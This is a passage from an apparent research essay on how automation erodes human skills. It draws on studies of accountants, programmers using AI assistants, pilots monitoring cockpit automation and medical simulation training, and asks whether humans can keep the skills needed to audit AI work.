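The doctors in all three studies still examined patients themselves. Many members of a practice community would be people whose work a machine had taken over years earlier, and a study of accountants is closer to their situation. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher now at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, and his team described accountants who had used a non-AI automated system continuously for more than ten years. According to Lenharo, when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

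These accountants are only one group, but their loss of skill is easier to interpret than a lower detection rate, because reduced attention can explain why a doctor overlooks an adenoma but not why an accountant no longer knows how to do a task. The accountants had also kept their jobs throughout, so years of employment in a field don't guarantee that someone could still audit it.

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the research on skill retention. According to Gan and Gan, they found that unused cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy fade faster than physical ones, and airline pilots who rely on automation show a similar pattern. Auditing is cognitive and demands accuracy, so it is harder for a community to preserve than a manual craft.

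It is harder to say how fast an auditor's skill would fade. Gan and Gan cite research showing that skill retention in safety-critical jobs depends on how well people first learned the skill, how complex the task is, and whether they get refreshers. They treat the rate of decay as something each organisation would have to measure for its own staff. The Polish case involved three months of partial reliance and the accountants' case involved ten years of full reliance, so they are too different to give a general figure.

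### Programmers and pupils who learned with AI

Researchers can study learning more rigorously because they can decide at random who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The participants regularly used the programming language Python, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none knew Trio. Half the participants could use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks.

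Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding the concepts behind the library. It left out writing code, which Shen and Tamkin considered less important for overseeing AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz most like an audit. AI users had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this is how they learned to debug.

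The researchers also watched recordings of the participants at work and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives these results:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
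| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable engineers may have asked better questions. Still, the table suggests that people can learn while using AI. The two people who scored 86% worked much like those who delegated everything, except that they questioned the assistant about its code afterwards. Most of the others who learned well with AI did about as well as people without it, so the assistant taught them nothing extra. The lowest scores came from people who had the AI do the checking, which is a bad sign for reviewers who ask one AI to review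 another's work.

The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model, used through a chat window. Today's coding agents do far more of the job unprompted and leave the programmer fewer errors to learn from.

Schoolchildren showed a similar gap between the work they produced and what they had learned. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, some of whom used one of two AI tools in practice sessions. One was a fairly unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, and the other was a tutor designed to make students work through the problem. According to Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026), students with the chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students with no AI, and students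 with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI.

The tutor group did about as well in the exam as the students without AI, despite more than doubling their practice scores. A community that trains auditors could therefore use an AI coach without doing harm, if the coach withholds answers. It would still need an unaided test to tell whether members were ready to audit, because their scores with the coach would not be evidence of that.

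### Workers who kept what AI had taught them

AI assistance sometimes leaves people more capable. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Tsipursky recounts that when the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

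Tsipursky offers a possible reason for the contrast with the mathematics students. A support agent can edit the suggested reply, see how the customer reacts, and apply the lesson to the next customer, while a student who copies a solution skips the work that was supposed to teach them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people learn good judgement when feedback is prompt and clear.

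The support agents may be an exception. Shen and Tamkin mention two other studies in which the benefit disappeared once people stopped using the AI. In one, people wrote better posts and emails with AI, but their later writing without it was no better. In the other, consultants with no technical background could do data-science tasks only while they had AI, which the researchers likened to wearing an "exoskeleton". Even lasting gains would be of limited use to an auditor, who could learn to miss the same problems the AI misses while learning what it does well.

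Another reason for optimism is that some lost skills stop mattering. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), he says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Few programmers will suffer from forgetting the exact syntax of a language if an AI can always supply it.

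Chehade's example shows that a backup skill can become unnecessary once the technology improves enough, but somebody has to be able to tell that it has improved. Surgeons could tell by whether their patients recovered. Faults in AI-written code or contracts may stay hidden until long after the work is in use, and people would need the skill they risk losing to find them. It would be reasonable to lose some skills, but the ability to detect errors should be among the last to go.

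### Why never-skilling is harder to repair

People who have lost a skill often need only a refresher. Gan and Gan note that an American reactor operator who falls short of the required shifts can return to active duty after 40 hours of supervised work. Learning a skill from scratch takes much longer. Pedersen and colleagues cite research estimating that trainees need 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to detect adenomas adequately. Weekly meetings could plausibly maintain an expert's skills, but training a new expert that way would be slow.

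Never-skilling is also harder to notice than deskilling, because someone who has always worked with AI has no earlier unaided record for comparison, and their assisted work may look excellent. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after AI was introduced. An editorial published with the study warned that trainees could come to depend on the AI devices, which could hide gaps in their skill until they have to work without them.

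Beginners are poor judges of these gaps in their own skills. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and at least 95% of them overestimated how well they had done. This matters more for amateurs than for hospital trainees, because amateurs usually choose what to practise. A former expert who has become slow at tracing a bug is likely to notice and work on it, but a newcomer may not know they lack that skill.

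Tsim and colleagues also discuss *mis-skilling*, in which a person learns a flawed version of a skill and believes it is correct. In one experiment they cite, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. A community whose members all learned this way could practise diligently and still pass the same errors on to new members.

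To prevent this, a community needs teachers who learned the work without AI and are still able to teach it. Rinta-Kahila expects that programmers, accountants and lawyers who get no hands-on experience may never understand the foundations of their fields well. If he is right, a club of retired professionals who only keep up their own skills would not outlast its members. To continue, it would have to take in beginners early, give them whole tasks to do by hand, and correct their mistakes for years before relying on them as auditors.

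## Manual flying programmes for pilots

Airlines and their regulators have worried since at least the 1990s that pilots are losing skills they now mostly leave to machines. Pilots can keep their skills more easily than hobbyists can, because they are paid, licensed and regularly tested. Their work is also close to auditing AI, since they supervise a machine that is nearly always right and have to catch its errors. Studies suggest that pilots retain their physical flying skills fairly well, but retain less of the mental skills they need to check the machine.

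### What the automation leaves to the crew

A modern airliner divides the work of flying among several systems. The flight director calculates how the pilot should move the controls, the autopilot moves them, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Before departure, the crew enters the route into the flight management computer as a series of points with altitudes and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from each point to the next. An alerting system monitors for failures, warns the crew and often recommends a remedy.

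Pilots usually fly by hand only around take-off and landing. At three large airlines, they did so for less than five minutes of the average flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas. For the rest of the flight, the crew's job is mostly to check the computer's work. For example, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), pilots should make their own rough calculation when the computer works out where to begin the descent, and consult a chart when it turns onto a new course to make sure the course is right.

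Pilots can also switch the automation off in stages. If they disconnect the autopilot but keep the flight director on, they move the controls themselves but follow the flight director's guidance. If they turn off the flight director too, they fly on *raw data*, which means they read the basic instruments and work out every control movement themselves. A pilot who says they often fly by hand may therefore get very little practice at working out those movements, if they usually leave the flight director on.

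### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues say American rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months.

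Today's airline pilots fly constantly, but with automation. Casner and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for them by recruiting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. In a simulator, the pilots flew with full automation, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and on raw data. A copilot working for the researchers carried out tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

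The pilots' handling skills were largely intact. During arrivals on raw data, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time and more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time. With the autopilot on, they did so 8% and 2% of the time, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off, so these skills had lasted without much practice.

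Pilots sometimes flew worse with partial automation than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their speed targets while following the flight director by hand, compared with 6% while flying by hand from raw instrument readings. Casner and colleagues thought this busy phase of flight had overwhelmed the pilots.

The pilots were much weaker at navigation. With the flight management computer taken away, they had to navigate by VOR, an older method that uses radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had learned it in basic training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could still tune the beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and failed to descend to it. Only one pilot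 completed the exercise without a significant error.

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they had stopped regularly checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next, tasks the computer normally does for them. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

The last test came closest to an audit. Without telling the pilots, the researchers switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults:

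| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they were weaker at responding to it. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, although a working one was available in the cockpit. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. A code reviewer would make a similar mistake by remarking that the payment retries look odd and approving the change anyway.

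The test probably overstates how well people notice errors, because the pilots knew that researchers were watching and the faults appeared on dials in front of them. A missing safeguard in AI-written code gives no such sign, so an auditor would need to be at least as alert as these pilots and more persistent in following up a suspicion.

Seven pilots said that their airline at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Their view is supported by a 2013 experiment that some of them ran, which compared the scripted emergencies typical of airline training with less predictable ones and found that what pilots had practised might not carry over to surprises. If auditors are similar, a practice community that keeps reusing the same planted errors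 will mostly teach its members to find those errors.

### Wandering attention

About every two minutes during the simulator flights, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they flew on raw data. In the navigation test, pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. The pilots whose minds had wandered most set off the stall warning most often.

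Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who let their thoughts drift while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. The study cannot confirm this. It tested each pilot once, so it did not measure how much skill anyone had lost, and pilots who were less able to begin with may also have been more easily distracted.

As with the Polish doctors, the remedy depends on whether the problem is lost skill or lost attention. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer more often, or follow what it is doing more actively on ordinary flights. Like Bainbridge, they doubt that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

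### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave pilots a demanding manual flying task in a simulator, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion flew it poorly. The pilots' performance depended on how much they had flown by hand recently, not over their whole careers.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reached the same conclusion from a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew a precision approach on raw data. Short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17 landings a month, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, who made two or three. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The two groups flew different types of aircraft, which may explain part of the gap.

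Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found by contrast that pilots of large long-haul aircraft did about as well as pilots of smaller ones. He had 30 American airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing, and an examiner marked them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Average marks ran from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, which pilots rarely fly without automation. But Gillen compared only 12 pilots with 18 on a coarse scale, so he could easily have missed a difference that Haslbeck and Hoermann could measure.

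These results are compatible with Casner's finding that handling skills were largely intact, though they look worse. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while the other researchers measured precision or compared pilots with a licensing standard. After long disuse, pilots still seem able to control the aircraft, but less accurately than before.

Gillen's pilots were also overconfident. All of them at least somewhat agreed that they could fly most of the tested manoeuvres on raw data, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They probably did much of that flying with the flight director on, which would explain why it had not kept them up to standard. Kahneman and Klein's advice to put little weight on an expert's confidence applies here too, and so does the argument against certifying auditors by counting their hours.

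Gillen also gives a reason why an auditor might need to be able to do the work being audited. Pilots who can fly on raw data without much effort have more attention left for the rest of the situation, including noticing faults. Crews also quickly spot a failed display by checking raw data.

Pilots may regain lost handling skill quickly. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes as finding that pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. Five minutes may be too long in an emergency, but most people auditing AI work could spend an hour practising first. It is less clear that the ability to diagnose faults would return as fast.

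### What regulators asked for and what they measured

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, reported an increase in manual handling errors. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, both in training and on ordinary flights.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether this had happened. According to its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data to check the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the office visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these restricted it to "low-threat"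 environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

Official tests did not fill the gap, because pilots could pass many of them with some automation on. One examiner told the office that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes while being graded. Organisations that test auditors should expect the same behaviour and test them without AI.

Regulators knew even less about how well pilots watched the automation. In 1994, accident investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents they reviewed. The DOT Office of Inspector General later examined 19 simulator training plans and found that only five specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for pilots' calls to each other. The office recommended measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots'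 monitoring. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected basing training on such measures.

Aviation sets a discouraging precedent for AI. It has licences, examiners, simulators and detailed flight records, yet its American regulator still had no good way to tell whether pilots were supervising automation properly. This is partly because a pilot who is watching closely looks much like one who is daydreaming. Planted faults would show which pilots were paying attention, as they did in Casner's simulator.

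New FAA rules have since required simulator training in manoeuvres such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. A second FAA alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), lists Casner's study as related guidance and encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole arrivals and departures by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill, and recommends unexpected ones. It also links manual flying errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills, which fits Casner's results. Most of this later guidance is not binding.

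Neither the 2017 alert nor the 2022 guidance sets a minimum amount of manual flying on ordinary flights. Both advise airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. American reactor operators, by contrast, must work a fixed number of shifts each quarter.

The evidence for a practice quota is still missing. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to calculate how often pilots should practise, using the formula R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt). R(0) is the pilot's skill at the last practice, R(t) is what remains after time t, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If a pilot loses 30% of a skill in four months, λ is about 0.09 a month, and the pilot falls below 80% of the original level after two and a half months. Leonidov takes the 30% from Casner and colleagues, but their figure was the share of the variation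 in navigation errors explained by wandering attention. They did not measure any decline over time. The formula may be reasonable, but the 30% figure is not a sound basis for a practice schedule.

### Why pilots avoid practising

Pilots who want to fly by hand are often restricted or discouraged from doing so. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020). Many had few opportunities to fly manually because of regulations or their airline's policy. Only 36% said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. At some airlines, managers dealt so strictly with deviations from the planned flight path that pilots avoided manual flying for fear of discipline.

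Airlines detect these deviations by analysing data recorded on every flight. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a smaller survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines, which found the same fear. One respondent wrote that pilots don't want to show up in the data as "the bad guys". Another said that less experienced pilots, who most need the practice, do less of it than experienced ones. About 30% of respondents admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

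Monitoring could make auditors equally cautious. A company that records every false alarm and missed error, and uses the figures in appraisals, gives its reviewers a reason to agree with the AI. RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate more variation from pilots who are practising, and IATA wants airlines to use monitoring data without punishing anyone. Both ask airlines to separate practice from appraisal, which is easier if the practice doesn't affect real passengers.

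American and European regulators disagree about whether pilots should practise manual flying on passenger flights. FlightGlobal describes Europeans as wary because flight data show more unstable approaches when airlines allow it, while Americans favour it when conditions are safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is still the more cautious: in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual flying "when feasible" but wants airlines to assess carefully when to permit it.

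An accident that Ebbatson describes supports both sides, because practising on a real flight caused serious damage, but the pilot plainly needed the practice. The crew of an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport in fairly good weather chose to fly by hand with the flight director on. They had not set the flight director to the right mode, so it never prompted them to descend. When they noticed, they switched it off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not steady the aircraft, which landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway.

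A simulator avoids that risk but is less realistic. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the 2025 survey, argues that simulators are too forgiving, don't reproduce the traffic, fatigue and surprise of real flying, and don't build the same confidence. Software and document reviewers can practise on copies of real work without putting anyone at risk.

### Private pilots and gliders

Private pilots are aviation's closest equivalent to an amateur practice community. *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025), a study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, used public tracking data to follow 90 light aircraft, each owned by one private pilot, for eight months. The median aircraft flew for six hours in that time, and 24 did not fly at all.

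The researchers compared these figures with an earlier experiment, in which newly qualified private pilots who flew about 51 hours in eight months kept their skills better than those who flew about five. The difference was greatest in slow flight, which matters just before landing, when a stall can be fatal. Only five of the 90 tracked aircraft flew 51 hours or more. Of the less active aircraft that the researchers could assess, 9% showed any sign of slow-flight practice.

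The experiment compared only two groups, so 51 hours is not a proven minimum, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between the two groups' hours. The tracking also followed aircraft rather than pilots, so it may have missed hours that owners flew in other aircraft. Even so, a median of six hours is very close to the hours flown by the group whose skills had faded.

In a separate survey of 126 private pilots, 89% thought they flew enough to stay proficient. Their median was 60 hours a year, far more than the tracked aircraft flew, possibly because the researchers recruited them through aviation newsletters and online forums. Only about a quarter reached the 77 hours a year equivalent to 51 hours in eight months. Flying attracts many enthusiasts, but their enthusiasm doesn't ensure enough practice, and most of them don't notice the shortfall. A community of amateur auditors would need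 regular tests to identify which members were still practising.

Amateur flying might still help professional pilots. In *High-Alpha Culture* (Rosenkrans, 2014), Sarah Kelman, an easyJet captain and gliding instructor, argues that it does. Glider pilots routinely fly close to a stall and practise recovering from one. They must also plan for the launch cable breaking, and they can't abort a landing and try again. Kelman believes this experience gives airline pilots spare mental capacity in an emergency and makes them readier to check the flight management system for gross errors.

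Most of the support for this is opinion. Kelman mentions a training exercise in which crews lost all three systems that sense the aircraft's position and motion. She says pilots who also flew privately handled the exercise more smoothly and accurately, but she does not identify the study, and pilots who fly in their spare time may be keener or more skilful to begin with. Leonidov also cites research linking light-aircraft experience with stronger manual skills in airliners, but pilots who choose to fly light aircraft may differ from others in the same way. To test this, researchers could offer gliding lessons to randomly chosen airline pilots and repeat Casner's instrument faults with them a year later. Better handling alone would not show that gliding had made them better at checking the automation.

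### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy had to restore celestial navigation, a skill it had largely stopped teaching. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon and works out the ship's position from them. The US Naval Academy dropped its course when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, then brought the subject back in 2015 over fears that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Star sightings don't depend on GPS, so navigators can use them to detect a false GPS position as well as to find their position when the signal is lost.

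The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. Amateur sailors had also kept using sextants, but the academy had a stronger reason to continue because its students needed the subject to pass the Coast Guard's licensing examination. The requirement kept teachers employed and brought in new students every year, long after ships had stopped relying on the stars.

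## Medical simulation training

Hospitals have tested practice away from the job more thoroughly than airlines have. Junior doctors can learn a procedure on a mannequin, and researchers can then count how many of the doctors' patients get infections or injuries. This training works very well for short procedures and probably for some emergencies. There is less evidence about training for judgement, but the UK already tests the people who read mammograms much as one might test AI auditors.

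### Mastery learning

Doctors traditionally learned a procedure on patients, by watching it, doing it and then teaching it. Their skill depended partly on which patients they happened to see. In *mastery learning*, trainees practise for as long as they need to reach a fixed standard. They first take a baseline test on a simulator, and an instructor marks their performance against a checklist. They then practise the weak steps with feedback and retake the test, aiming for a passing score that a panel of experts has set in advance. Anyone who falls short practises more and tries again until they pass.

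*Deliberate Practice and Mastery Learning* (McGaghie, Wayne and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. Of 58 new residents (doctors in specialist training) with little or no experience of the procedure, one passed the baseline test. After a three-hour course, 55 passed, and the other three needed less than an hour of extra practice. The researchers also tested 36 neurology residents who had learned on real patients, and only two passed.

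The comparison overstates the course's benefit, because its graduates had practised the items on the checklist and the neurology residents had not. But nearly half of the residents could not say where the needle should go in, which unfamiliarity with a checklist doesn't explain. Amateurs may therefore be held back more by having no one to test and correct them than by not having a job in the field.

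*Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known summary of this research. It pooled 14 studies of 633 learners, and all 14 favoured deliberate practice on simulators. The overall correlation between the type of training and learners' scores was 0.71, equivalent to a gap of about two standard deviations. The average simulator-trained learner would therefore outscore roughly 98% of the comparison group.

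That figure probably overstates the advantage over ordinary training. Four of the studies had no traditionally trained group and compared learners with their own scores before the course. Three of the review's authors led seven of the 14 studies between them. Many such studies also compare more teaching with less, and people who get extra teaching can be expected to do better. In *Comment on "Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance"*, Walsh (2014) made this criticism of a later experiment in spinal anaesthesia.

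Nursing schools have made a fairer comparison by varying how much of a whole course takes place on simulators. *The Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Versus Patient-Based Clinical Education in Nursing* includes three such studies. In two, results were similar with more and less simulation, and in the third they were better with more. This suggests that simulators can replace some work with patients, a more modest claim than the 2011 review's but still useful for practice communities.

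A bigger limitation for auditing is that the 2011 review mostly covers procedures done by hand. McGaghie and colleagues say it does not cover medical decision-making or judgement under pressure, and that nobody knew whether deliberate practice would suit those skills. Researchers have since extended mastery learning to reading X-rays, breaking bad news and managing prolonged seizures. In the seizure study, 16 neurology residents raised their median checklist score from 44% to 94%, and their scores had not fallen significantly in unannounced tests on the wards up to eight months later. Managing a seizure takes some judgement, but the residents were following a known protocol, which auditors often lack.

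### Catheters in patients

A central venous catheter is a tube that a doctor threads into a large vein in the neck or chest. Poor technique can puncture a lung or an artery, or let bacteria into the blood. Jeffrey Barsuk and his team at Northwestern University in Chicago taught residents to insert these catheters through mastery learning. In one of their studies, average simulator scores rose from 50.6% to 93.9% for the neck vein and from 48.4% to 91.5% for the vein under the collarbone.

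The team then studied whether patients benefited. *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (2009) compares infections in an intensive care unit before and after 92 residents took the course. The rate fell from 3.20 to 0.50 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient spending one day with a catheter). In the hospital's surgical intensive care unit, where residents had lectures but no simulator training, the rate rose slightly over the same period, from 4.86 to 5.26, according to Muder in *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*.

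Muder, a hospital epidemiologist, was convinced that the training worked because the hospital had introduced no other new measures against these infections at the time. But the study was not randomised, and he could not tell whether the residents had become better with the needle or just more careful about sterility. *Performance of medical residents in sterile techniques* reports a randomised trial in which residents who practised on a simulator and watched a video had better sterile technique than those who only watched the video. That supports the second explanation, though both could be true. A pilot study by Barsuk's team found no difference in two other harms, collapsed lungs and punctured arteries, which MDedge says the researchers partly attributed to the small sample.

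To find out how long the skill lasted, Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues retested residents on the simulator. These are the numbers who reached the passing score:

| When tested | Neck vein | Vein under the collarbone |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 46 of 49 (94%) | 47 of 49 (96%) |
| Six months later | 28 of 34 (82%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Twelve months later | 27 of 31 (87%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

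The declines were not statistically significant, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real one. Different residents failed each time. A community that wanted to keep its auditors up to standard would therefore have to retest all of them, because it could not predict who would fail next.

These residents were also inserting catheters in real patients between tests. The study therefore shows that skill learned on a simulator lasts when people go on to use it at work, but not whether it would last in someone who only practised. McGaghie and colleagues cite evidence that resuscitation skills learned this way last up to 18 months, though the people studied were also using those skills on real patients.

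A 1967 comparison of military pilots is closer to the situation of a practice community. *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention (Gawron, 2019), describes how Caines and Danoff compared pilots who had flying duties with pilots who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to navigation and bombing, and those who had flown this way for two years or more did worse than the rest. The largest problems came when pilots had to take in a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and nothing indicates that the proficiency flights were deliberate practice. Still, the comparison suggests that practice alone may slow the loss of a skill without stopping it.

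Gawron's review is more encouraging about the practice and equipment needed to maintain skills. The level people reached at the end of their original training best predicted how much they retained, and they usually regained that level in under half as many practice trials as they had first needed. Fidelity, or how closely practice matches the real task in what it teaches, mattered little for at least one skill. Sixty army trainees learned to operate a missile launch console on a working console, an unpowered one or a reproduction, and all three groups retained the procedure equally well. A practice community might be able to use cheap materials for skills like this if it first trained people to a high standard.

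### Emergencies too rare to learn on the job

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have minutes to free the baby, and pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Shoulder dystocia happened in about 2% of births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, so any one midwife or doctor saw it only occasionally. In 2000 the hospital began training all its maternity staff in a one-day course on emergencies, which included just 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia.

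Draycott and colleagues compared births before and after the training in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (2008). Staff used the McRoberts position, in which the mother's thighs are pressed back against her abdomen, in 29% of cases before the training and 87% afterwards. The share of affected babies with any injury at birth fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Crofts and colleagues later extended the comparison to twelve years in *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016), counting nerve injuries alone:

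| | Before training (1996–99) | Early training (2001–04) | Late training (2009–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Staff used at least one recognised manoeuvre | 46.3% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Baby had a brachial plexus injury at birth | 7.4% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

None of the 562 babies in the last period had a nerve injury that lasted more than a year. The number of nerve injuries fell from 24 in the first period to six in the second, while total births fell by less than a fifth. This suggests that the injury rate did not fall merely because trained staff noticed and recorded milder cases of shoulder dystocia. 2 Minute Medicine's *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training* raises two other concerns, that the study relied on what staff wrote in patients' charts and that the hospital did more caesareans after the training began.

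Results elsewhere are mixed. In Helsinki, where staff trained for three hours every week, the share of shoulder dystocia cases that led to permanent nerve injury fell from 43.5% to 6.0%, according to MDedge. Helsinki's starting figure is so much higher than Bristol's that staff there had probably been recording only the worst cases. Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026) reported in *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* that injuries at a Texas hospital fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of all deliveries. That fall was not statistically significant, and the hospital had started training because injuries were rising, so the rate might have come down anyway.

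In the most rigorous test, twelve Scottish maternity units were assigned to start the emergency training in random order. Researchers followed more than 87,000 births and found no improvement in the share of babies who were in poor condition five minutes after birth. This outcome is much broader than nerve injury after shoulder dystocia, so it could have hidden a benefit in those few cases. But two units never ran the training, and the rest varied widely in what they taught. The Health Foundation, a British charity, had reported during the rollout that Scottish units were struggling to release staff to attend. The same course that worked in a committed hospital in Bristol can fail when an organisation doesn't make time for it.

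The Bristol results still matter for auditing, because serious errors in good AI systems may also be too rare for people to learn from experience. Half-hour practice sessions seem to have kept a whole hospital ready for an emergency that most staff seldom met. However, the staff had only a few manoeuvres to remember, and a stuck shoulder is obvious, whereas an auditor would also have to practise finding the problem.

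### Skills that newer methods displace

Open surgery is a better parallel for work that AI takes over, because a newer method removes cases on which people used to learn. Surgeons now do many routine abdominal operations by keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, using a camera and small incisions. Trainees therefore get fewer chances to do open surgery, though surgeons still use it when bleeding or scarring makes keyhole surgery unsafe.

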